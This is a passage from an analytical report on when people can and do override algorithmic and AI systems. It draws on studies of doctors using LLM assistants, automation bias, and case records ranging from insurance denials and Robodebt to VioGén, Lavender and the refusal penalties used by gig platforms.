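*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. MIT Sloan reports that the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations worked best in tasks where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content.

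People who are better than the system at a task can usually also tell when to take its advice, but those who are worse at it may not be able to, and then they override some of its good answers. If that is right, overrides will help in fewer jobs as AI improves. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their averages come from much weaker systems than organisations use now.

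Medical trials with language models suggest the problem has persisted. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI systems that give doctors a second opinion, summarises two such trials. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) gave doctors AI input as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again the doctors had no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

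Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to show where the doctors' advantage goes. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered 16 exam-style questions each. They then saw the answer of an AI assistant, built on the model Llama 4 Scout, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that the assistant alone was right about 87.5% of the time. Sorting the 736 decisions by who was right gives this picture:

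| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Assistant wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The doctors avoided 31 of the assistant's 92 mistakes, or about a third. They got a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the assistant was right, or about 10%. Both rates are somewhat worse than the 40% and 5% assumed in the cost model. If the hospital had required them to use the assistant's answers, they would have got 36 more questions right.

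The doctors still knew things that the assistant did not. If they had kept all their own correct answers and accepted all of the assistant's correct ones, they would have scored 94%, well above what either scored alone, but they had no way to tell which answer to trust.

A more accurate model makes this harder. GPT-5 alone answered about 93% of a larger set of questions from the same collection correctly, and newer models have since replaced it. If doctors departed from a system that accurate at the same rates as in the trial, then in 1,000 questions they would correct about 24 of its 70 wrong answers and change about 97 of its 930 right answers to wrong ones. With the weaker assistant, they would correct 42 and change 91 to wrong ones. The number of right answers lost for each wrong one corrected would rise from about two to about four. In practice, doctors might learn to defer more to a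 better system, which would reduce both the corrections and the losses.

Exam questions also put doctors at a disadvantage, because everything relevant is already in the text. A doctor in a clinic can feel a lump or notice that the patient hesitates before answering. The trial measures how well doctors spot an AI's errors when they have no more information than it has, which is probably when people have the least to add.

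People's knowledge can be useful even when their overrides are not. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people with several AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. A doctor's independent answer adds information to a pooled decision, in which nobody has the final say. If the same doctor could veto the decision, they might do so in the wrong cases.

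### How a check weakens while it stays in force

Staff who keep the power to override a system may still seldom use it well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 field experiment in college admissions, cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Not everyone comes to agree with the system. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges followed the recommendations of one widely used bail algorithm only 70% of the time. But judges are unusually independent, and they don't lose bonuses for disagreeing with software.

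Automation bias can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to real clinics, because the experimenters had invented the suggestions and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

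A system that shows its sources may be even harder to resist. In 48 cases in Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor started with the right answer and the assistant disagreed. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so those who were already wavering may have judged them generously. But the pattern fits several older experiments, cited in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

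A manager who only counts how often staff give way to an AI can miss the harm done by time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. Experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not increase that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger, because experts in a hurry moved further towards the AI's figure.

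The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. At work, the extra effort is often a written reason or a supervisor's signature, which the employer requires only for departures from the system. The experiment suggests that these small inconveniences deter some justified overrides.

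Having to justify only departures also changes who gets the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measures the effect of a recommendation by itself. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that bail judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The judges already had access to risk scores, and the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Decisions without money bail rose by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off, after adjustment for judges who had previously ignored the scores.

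The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so Albright argues that it influenced their decisions by changing the consequences they would face for a mistake. If a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Albright infers this from the judges' decisions and did not measure blame directly, but a theory that recommendations only inform people would not predict the change in those decisions.

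In Kentucky the effect was to release more people on easier terms, but the same incentive can work in the other direction. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a judge who privately knows that a defendant is safe but fears the repercussions of releasing someone the algorithm recommends jailing. The judge follows the algorithm, and the court loses the knowledge that was its main reason for having a judge. They suggest that the algorithm give no recommendation in the cases where its predictions are least certain. Some employers penalise overrides outright.

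Finally, people may lose the skill they need to recognise an error. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The study was observational, so another change over the same months may explain the drop.

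A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, and after its removal did no worse than at the start. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. It is therefore still uncertain whether a period of AI use makes doctors worse at this task, and neither study followed anyone who had learned to work only with AI.

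### When overrides help

An override is most likely to be right when the person knows something relevant that the system does not. Brandt's bank statement counts if the system reads only posting dates, but a general feeling that the customer sounds honest may not. As AI systems read more of the file, staff will probably have less of this private information, until it consists mainly of things that nobody writes down. An employer could find out how much remains by asking staff who override to name the fact the system missed, and checking whether overrides with a named fact turn out better.

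The fault also has to be visible. Brandt can compare two dates in a few seconds, but she could not check a fraud score that combined hundreds of variables. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. The Allegheny call workers kept their access to the original records, and such access may therefore do more good than the system's explanation of itself.

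People also need to learn how their overrides turned out, but most jobs give them a distorted view. A bail judge hears about it when a released defendant commits a violent crime, but never learns which jailed defendants would have caused no trouble. Brandt hears from the customers who complain. Her insurer could give her a more accurate picture by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of claims, including some she did not change, and telling her the results. These reviews would also supply some of the outcome data whose absence makes overrides so hard to study.

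In a study by Goh and colleagues, doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but they worked more slowly. An employer who introduces AI to speed up the work may be unwilling to pay for the extra time.

It may be worth letting people refuse even where overrides do more harm than good. An officer who overrides has to be right about what should happen instead, while one who refuses and passes the case to a reviewer only has to notice that something may be wrong. In the dermatology trial, doctors replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 67 times and a wrong answer with a correct one 31 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. If they had instead referred those 98 cases to a reliable reviewer, the reviewer would have corrected the 31 wrong answers and kept the 67 correct ones.

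## Case records: professionals and officials held to a system's output

Workers who depart from a system's output may miss a target, need a supervisor's permission or lose their job, whereas a doctor who rejects an AI's answer in a trial risks only a lower score. Journalists, courts, auditors and public inquiries have described several such workplaces in detail. Their evidence varies in quality, from sworn statements and official findings to anonymous accounts.

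### A target based on nH Predict

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, went into a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. She was insured through a Medicare Advantage plan, the privately run version of the American public scheme for older people. An algorithm called nH Predict compared her with similar patients in a database of six million and estimated she could leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars, according to *Finalist*, a series by Ross and Herman (2023) for the health news site STAT.

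UnitedHealth Group, America's largest health insurer, bought the tool's maker, naviHealth, in 2020. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) recounts that STAT later obtained internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, down from 3%, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

One percent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours. That left almost no room for clinical judgement if managers applied the target to each patient, but if they applied it to a coordinator's average, she could let one patient stay longer as long as another left early. Amber Lynch, a former care coordinator, told STAT that naviHealth dismissed her in 2023, partly for missing the target and partly for being behind on paperwork.

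The company denies that the tool decides anything. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers write that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, may approve care but not deny it. Coordinators who can't tell whether a patient still qualifies refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company maintains that they do so by applying Medicare's criteria to each patient, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help choose the date of the next review, but they make the final choice of date.

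Even if all of this is accurate, a target for coordinators could increase denials without any doctor looking at the prediction. A coordinator who needs a stay to end near day 16.6 has a reason to refer the patient on day 15 instead of approving another week. The doctor then makes a genuine decision, but about a case the coordinator might not otherwise have referred. The company correctly argues that coordinators' targets can't show that doctors relied on nH Predict, but the targets could still increase denials in this way.

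Walter's records are harder to reconcile with the company's description. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter no longer met the criteria. But UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer.

Nobody has published figures on how often coordinators let patients stay well beyond the prediction. The 1% target shows what managers wanted, and Lynch's account is one person's report of how it affected her, but neither shows how closely 2,000 people complied.

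### What the denial figures measure

News reports often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. Potter traces the figure to a lawsuit by patients' families, who allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would review the other 9,980 denials, and the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than most.

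*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. Its data cover many more patients, but they concern admission to a facility, whereas the 1% target concerned length of stay. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests.

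The Senate staff also found minutes of a 2021 meeting about a separate tool for sorting requests. In testing, clinicians who used it worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed, so the tool may have improved their decisions. The staff's warning that reviewers "may face pressure to rubber-stamp" such recommendations describes a risk, not an observed effect.

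In June 2026 the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review of requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals. So insurers reversed at least 17 of every 100 refusals, and 82 were not appealed. NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers refused 11% of those they handled themselves. Patients who appealed NaviHealth's refusals won 97% of the time.

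A reversal rate of 97% suggests that something was wrong with the first decisions, but it doesn't show that software was the cause. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before these data. Insurers told Healthcare Dive that many refusals result from faulty paperwork, which a doctor can correct on appeal. The inspector general's staff accepted that their data couldn't show which refusals were inappropriate.

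### The lawsuits in late 2026

The families' case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. The court will decide whether the company kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. No court has yet ruled on what nH Predict did. Even if the families won, coordinators would gain no right to depart from a target, because the remaining claims concern the company's promise to patients.

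The case could still produce the best evidence so far about how the company treated its staff. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The company had objected that these records were private and spread over at least three databases. It had also warned that personnel files do not include managers' notes. The files may therefore omit informal reprimands, such as a manager telling a coordinator to watch her numbers.

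*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of all affected customers. A trial could begin from about 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) postponed the deadline for the families' expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. The court also let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families had opposed this in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), since they want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received.

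Potter notes that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action, and that Cigna is defending a separate case about a system called PxDx.

### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 from Cigna's internal records that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors signed off denials 50 at a time without opening the files.

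Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI. It also said that the system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that since the review takes place after treatment, nobody loses treatment because of it. Patients do get the treatment, but they may still have to pay the bill.

The record of time spent is strong evidence that the doctors were not examining individual claims, but much weaker evidence that they were unable to. ProPublica's reporting on PxDx describes a process that made it easy to approve a batch, and doesn't identify a doctor whom Cigna punished for opening the files.

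Another Cigna doctor, Debby Day, did describe such pressure. She told ProPublica in 2024 that she checked cases herself even when nurses had recommended a denial, and that managers had threatened to fire her because this made her too slow. Cigna said it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations. Day's account is about productivity targets rather than software, since nurses made the recommendations, but a doctor using PxDx under the same targets would have had the same reason to hurry.

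### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Hospitals use software to watch for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. An alert often triggers a protocol that the nurse must follow. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert she was sure was wrong. Her patient had leukaemia, which can produce blood counts that resemble those of an infection. Beebe drew the patient's blood anyway, as the protocol required. She could have overridden the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would have faced discipline if she was mistaken.

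Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 about a sepsis alert for a patient on dialysis. The protocol after an alert called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, which can be harmful when the kidneys don't work. Hart's supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. A doctor who happened to be nearby intervened, and the patient received the fluid slowly.

Both nurses gave their names, but these are still their own accounts. In a survey published in 2023 by the union National Nurses United, 24% of 1,042 nurses said an algorithm had prompted them to make a choice they thought was against a patient's interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override it, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union was campaigning on the issue, nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the override figures are based on only about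 250 people.

Independent research supports the nurses' view that these alerts are often wrong. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed about two-thirds of all patients who had sepsis.

A hospital could still reasonably require a blood test after every sepsis alert while letting a nurse hold back fluid until a doctor arrives. In the earlier cost model, with 88% of instructions wrong and the same assumptions about the officer's judgement, allowing refusal reduces overall harm if a needless response does more than about a sixtieth of the harm of a missed case. An unnecessary blood test may well do less harm than that, because untreated sepsis is so dangerous. Giving litres of fluid to a dialysis patient would do far more.

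### Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile

In 2014 Poland's job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person 24 questions and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned the profile that determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated furthest from finding work, could get very little. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that single mothers and people with disabilities were often put in this profile.

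Clerks had authority to change the result, and the government presented the computer as an aid to their decision. According to ministry data that Panoptykon obtained, they changed 0.58% of profiles. Panoptykon attributed this to lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say and belief that the computer was objective. The first two made it hard for clerks to overrule the computer, while the third is closer to automation bias.

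The 0.58% probably understates how much clerks resisted. Researchers who interviewed them found that some clerks steered a person's answers to get the profile the clerk wanted. A clerk who did this did not have to change the result, so she appeared in the official data as agreeing with it. Brandt might do something similar if her claims system let her correct a payment date but not a decision.

Poland's audit office criticised the scheme, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it because the government had used a regulation instead of a statute to specify what data to collect. The ruling did not help clerks who thought a profile was wrong. Parliament abolished profiling in 2019.

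### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one rule, without AI, to hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had each person's income for the whole year, so the system spread that income evenly across the year.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The system divides his A$26,000 by 26 and treats his income as A$1,000 in every fortnight. He appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits, and unless he can produce old payslips, he receives a demand for repayment.

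Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such mismatches individually, about 20,000 a year. Automation raised the number to as many as 20,000 a week. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government eventually refunded or cancelled about A$1.7 billion in debts.

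Staff saw the fault early. Colleen Taylor, a long-serving compliance officer, told the Commission that the process prevented staff from using evidence already in people's files to correct a debt. She wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain what was going wrong, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

Like Brandt, she could see that the system was wrong but could not correct it. She complained at the highest level open to her, but the people who received her complaint were also responsible for defending the scheme.

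Human review did no better, even though reviewers could change the result. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same kind of debt didn't learn of them. Later that year the government did not renew his appointment, though the timing doesn't establish that his rulings were the reason.

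The evidence here is much stronger than in the insurance cases. The Commission could compel witnesses and obtain confidential legal advice, and it published what it found. It also helped that the government had already conceded the debts were unlawful.

### Police who accepted the score

Since 2007 Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire (35 questions in a recent version), and the software assigns a risk level that determines what protection the police provide. Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low, but they keep the software's result about 95% of the time.

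In 2022 a man in Madrid killed his wife, Lobna Hemid, seven weeks after VioGén had rated her risk as low. The New York Times examined 98 such killings in 2024 and found that the system had put 55 of the women in its two lowest categories. Many of the deaths would fall in those categories even if the system ranked risk well, because most of the women police assess are in them, so the count doesn't measure the system's accuracy. The newspaper also reported that 14% of women rated at low risk suffered further harm, compared with 8% of those rated at negligible risk, so the ratings had some predictive value.

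Spain's interior ministry defends VioGén as an improvement on unaided judgement and points to a fall in repeat attacks since the system was introduced. In January 2025 the ministry launched a new version without the lowest risk category.

It's not clear that anything required these officers to accept the scores, since no target or threat of dismissal appears in the published accounts. But an officer who raises a score commits her station to more patrols or closer protection, and she may have to justify this to colleagues who are short of staff. If she accepts the score, she can say she followed procedure. In 2020 Spain's National High Court weakened that excuse by ordering the state to pay €180,000 to the family of a murdered woman whose risk the Civil Guard had rated at the lowest level. Completing the form did not fulfil the police's duty to protect her.

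The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could check a score against the county's records, but an officer taking a frightened woman's statement at night may have little information beyond her answers, which the software already has.

### Targets in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, so the allegations are hard to check. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and that he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The sources also said the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

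The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. In November 2023, it had acknowledged a different system, the Gospel, saying that automated tools helped it produce targets at a fast pace.

The military's use of software to generate targets more quickly is therefore documented, but the 20-second checks, the 10% error rate and the number of people marked all come from the anonymous officers. Six sources who broadly agree are more persuasive than one, but they may have served in the same units, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or the logs of who approved what.

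If the officers' account is right, they were under several kinds of pressure. Commanders had approved the use of Lavender's lists, superiors kept demanding more targets, and 20 seconds was too short to find a reason to doubt a name. The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders would have helped them little, because nothing showed which 10% of the names were wrong.

### What bound these people

| Person | Formal power to depart | What discouraged it | How often they departed |
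|---|---|---|---|
| Care coordinator, naviHealth | Could approve a longer stay | A reported 1% target, with discipline for missing it | Unknown |
| Doctor, Cigna's PxDx | Apparently could open the file | Batch approval | Rarely, judging by the time spent |
| Nurse with a sepsis alert | Varied; often needed permission | Discipline for a mistaken override | Unknown |
| Polish job-centre clerk | Could change the profile | Lack of time, fear of supervisors | 0.58% of cases |
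| Robodebt compliance officer | Very little | Departmental procedure | Unknown |
| Spanish police officer | Could raise the risk level | Possibly scarce resources | About 5% of cases |
| Israeli intelligence officer | Had to approve the target | Reported pressure for more targets, 20-second checks | Unknown |

In these cases, practical obstacles kept people from departing from the system's output more often than formal prohibitions did. Only the Robodebt staff and some of the nurses clearly lacked the authority to depart from it. Most of the others formally had that authority, so their organisations could truthfully say that a person made the decision. UnitedHealth, Cigna, the Polish government and the Israeli military all answered their critics in roughly this way.

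Lack of time is the most frequent obstacle, and it can make staff obey the system even if nobody intends that. A manager who wants more claims closed or more targets approved can cause this by raising the quota. Another obstacle is the need for permission. The Nevada nurse needed somebody senior to agree with him, and the first senior person he asked did not.

The low rates of departure in Poland and Spain are weak evidence by themselves. Most of the American bail judges did worse when they overrode their algorithm, so a rate of 5% might reflect good sense. That explanation is less likely in Poland, where clerks gave fear as a reason for not overriding the system and some changed the answers instead.

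No one in these cases successfully used a formal right to refuse. Lynch, by her own account, lost her job. Day received threats, and Taylor's department carried on regardless. Hart's patient was safe because a doctor was nearby.

### Why scandals are a biased sample

Refusal may sometimes work without appearing in these records. If a clerk changes a bad profile and her manager doesn't object, no journalist hears of it and no court opens a file. Employees who contact reporters are also more likely to have lost a dispute with their employer than to have won one. These records therefore can't show how often organisations punish or accept refusal.

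These case records can't show how much harm comes from binding staff to a system's output. If nine in ten organisations that used such systems bound their staff to the output, about nine in ten scandals would involve bound staff even if binding made no difference. To measure its effect, a researcher would also need to know about the organisations that used these systems and never had a scandal.

Scandals show in detail how people were held to a system's output, and that detail sometimes settles a question. The Robodebt inquiry established that staff had recognised an error and told the people in charge, which rules out the explanation that nobody could have known. The inspector general's review, by contrast, covered a whole month of requests, including thousands that nobody complained about, but contains nothing about what the reviewers thought or feared.

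The documents that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce could combine the two. They cover both coordinators who met the target and coordinators who missed it, and they start before the company used nH Predict for its own customers. If they become public, researchers could compare what happened to coordinators who kept close to the prediction with what happened to those who didn't, at least where a manager wrote it down.

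## Gig work: how platforms penalise saying no

Drivers and couriers take instructions from an app but are formally free to decline each job. Uber, DoorDash and similar platforms rely on this freedom when they class most of these workers as self-employed. A platform that wants workers to accept more jobs therefore can't simply order them to, but it can penalise refusal by withholding bonuses, lowering ratings or restricting access to later work.

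### One offer, step by step

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a report on American platforms, notes that Uber matches drivers to passengers partly by how likely each driver is to accept, based on past behaviour. A driver's earlier refusals may therefore affect which trips Uber offers her.

Moran has to work out what the trip is worth. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Rosenblat and Stark followed Uber drivers' online forums for nine months and interviewed seven drivers. The app then hid the destination until the driver accepted, so drivers could not tell a profitable trip from one that would lose money. In February 2022 Uber began introducing "Upfront Fares", which shows drivers where a trip is going and what it will pay. Uber still does not disclose its full pay formula, and Moran can't see what the next driver would get for the same trip. Arjun, a courier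 in Edinburgh, says in Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* that when he turns down an order for £3, the rider standing next to him may get it for £3.50 or £4.

A driver also has to decide quickly. The drivers Rosenblat and Stark studied had about 15 seconds to weigh the distance to the passenger, the fuel and the chance of a fare on the way back, sometimes while driving.

If Moran declines, the trip goes to someone else and her acceptance rate falls. The penalty for a low rate varies by platform, place and year. Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber expected drivers to accept 80% or 90% of requests and that drivers who fell short risked deactivation. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court described a milder penalty in London, where drivers below the required rate received a series of warnings and then lost access to the app for ten minutes. In April 2016, Uber said it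 would stop deactivating drivers in California and Massachusetts for declining too many trips.

DoorDash, the largest American food-delivery platform, rewards couriers for accepting offers. Human Rights Watch describes a pilot scheme in which couriers are offered the best-paid orders first if they accept at least 70% of offers, complete 95% of the orders they take, keep a customer rating of 4.7 and make 100 deliveries in 30 days. Couriers can choose an hourly rate through a mode called "Earn by Time", but they may then decline only one offer an hour.

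Cancelling a trip after accepting it usually has worse consequences than declining it. A driver in Beirut told Human Rights Watch that to keep Uber's top status he had to hold cancellations to 4% or less for three months. Frequent cancellations, late deliveries and low customer ratings are common grounds for deactivation. A driver who accepts a trip in haste and then sees that it is a bad one may therefore be safer completing it.

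Some drivers say that refusing trips leads directly to suspension. Susan, who drives for several platforms in Nairobi, said that her ratings fall when she declines or cancels trips. Her suspensions lasted 24 hours at first, then three days, then longer, and she fears the next could be permanent.

### What one refusal costs

Uber's "Quest" scheme pays drivers a bonus for completing a set number of trips by a deadline. Cindy L., a driver in San Francisco, could earn an extra $150 for 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70.

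Suppose Moran chooses the 70-trip option. At two trips an hour she needs 35 hours, or nearly nine hours a day. Late on the fourth day she has completed 69 trips when the app offers her another, with a pick-up 20 minutes away. It would pay $8 and cost her $12 in fuel and wear, so without the bonus she would lose $4 by accepting. But if she declines, she might not get another trip in time to earn the bonus.

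The table shows what refusing costs her on average, assuming that any replacement trip just breaks even. It gives two versions because the loss depends on whether a driver who misses the top target gets nothing or still gets the bonus for 60 trips.

| Chance that refusing makes her miss the target | If 69 trips earn no bonus | If 69 trips still earn $205 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Saves $1.30 | Saves $3.35 |
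| 10% | Costs $23 | Costs $2.50 |
| 50% | Costs $131 | Costs $28.50 |

In the harsher version, Moran should accept a trip that loses money if refusing it would raise her risk of missing the bonus by more than 1.5 percentage points. On the first day, refusing the same trip would have barely raised that risk, because she had plenty of time to replace it. Refusing a trip therefore puts the bonus at greater risk late in the period, when a driver is most tired and has most reason to stop.

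In 2021, DoorDash offered Mae D., a courier in Portland, Oregon, a $600 bonus for making 250 deliveries in two months. One order paid $10 for a 60-mile round trip. At the official American mileage rate for 2021, 56 cents a mile, the drive cost her $33.60, so she lost $23.60. Her cash loss was smaller, because the rate includes fixed costs such as insurance. She took the order because she thought she would miss the bonus if she was "picky".

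Human Rights Watch analysed her records and found that she completed 308 orders in 39 days, 58 more than she needed for the bonus. She could probably have turned this one down and still received it, but she had no way to know how many offers would come later. The bonus raised her earnings after mileage from $8.50 an hour to $14.04, four cents above Portland's minimum wage.

Under a required acceptance rate, the penalty also comes all at once. If a platform requires couriers to accept 70% of their last 100 offers, a courier can refuse 30 without affecting her status, but she loses the whole reward at the 31st. She then has to wait for old refusals to drop out of the count. At four offers an hour, each one stays there for 25 hours of work.

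None of these formulas includes the worker's reason for refusing. Turning down a drunk passenger lowers the acceptance rate as much as turning down a poorly paid trip.

### Unsafe instructions

Platforms may also penalise a worker for departing from an instruction during a job. *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place* (Enriquez, 2023) describes a driver whose app sends her down a street she knows is hazardous. The app tracks how closely she follows the route. If she takes a detour, she may get an automated warning or a lower score, and enough of these will end her work on the platform. If she obeys, she may damage her car and pay more for the repair than she earned. She often has no human manager to ask.

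The driver is a composite that Enriquez, a sociologist, based on interviews with workers. She writes that most workers lose their jobs for failing to obey "optimized" instructions in such conditions. She gives no figures, and the claim would be hard to test because platforms don't publish their reasons for deactivating workers.

Susan described the same pressure in Nairobi, where she protects her rating by accepting trips to places that feel unsafe. In the United States, Uber recorded 24,000 assaults and threats of assault against its drivers from 2017 to 2020.

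In China the pressure came from delivery times. Tech Brew's *When Algorithms Run the Workplace* reported in 2020 that several couriers for the two main food platforms, Ele.me and Meituan, said the app directed them to speed or ride against traffic. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* had published an investigation that September in which couriers said their deadlines kept getting shorter because they broke traffic rules to meet them and the system recorded the faster times. After a public outcry, Ele.me let customers agree to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan gave couriers eight minutes' leeway.

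These accounts include two kinds of instruction that the law may treat differently. A route that runs the wrong way down a street is an instruction to break the law, and a worker could refuse it on that ground, as the Texas deckhand did when his employer told him to pump out the bilges. But a platform can also set a deadline that nobody can meet legally, without mentioning traffic rules. It can then truthfully say that it never told anyone to run a red light, and a courier who runs one pays the fine.

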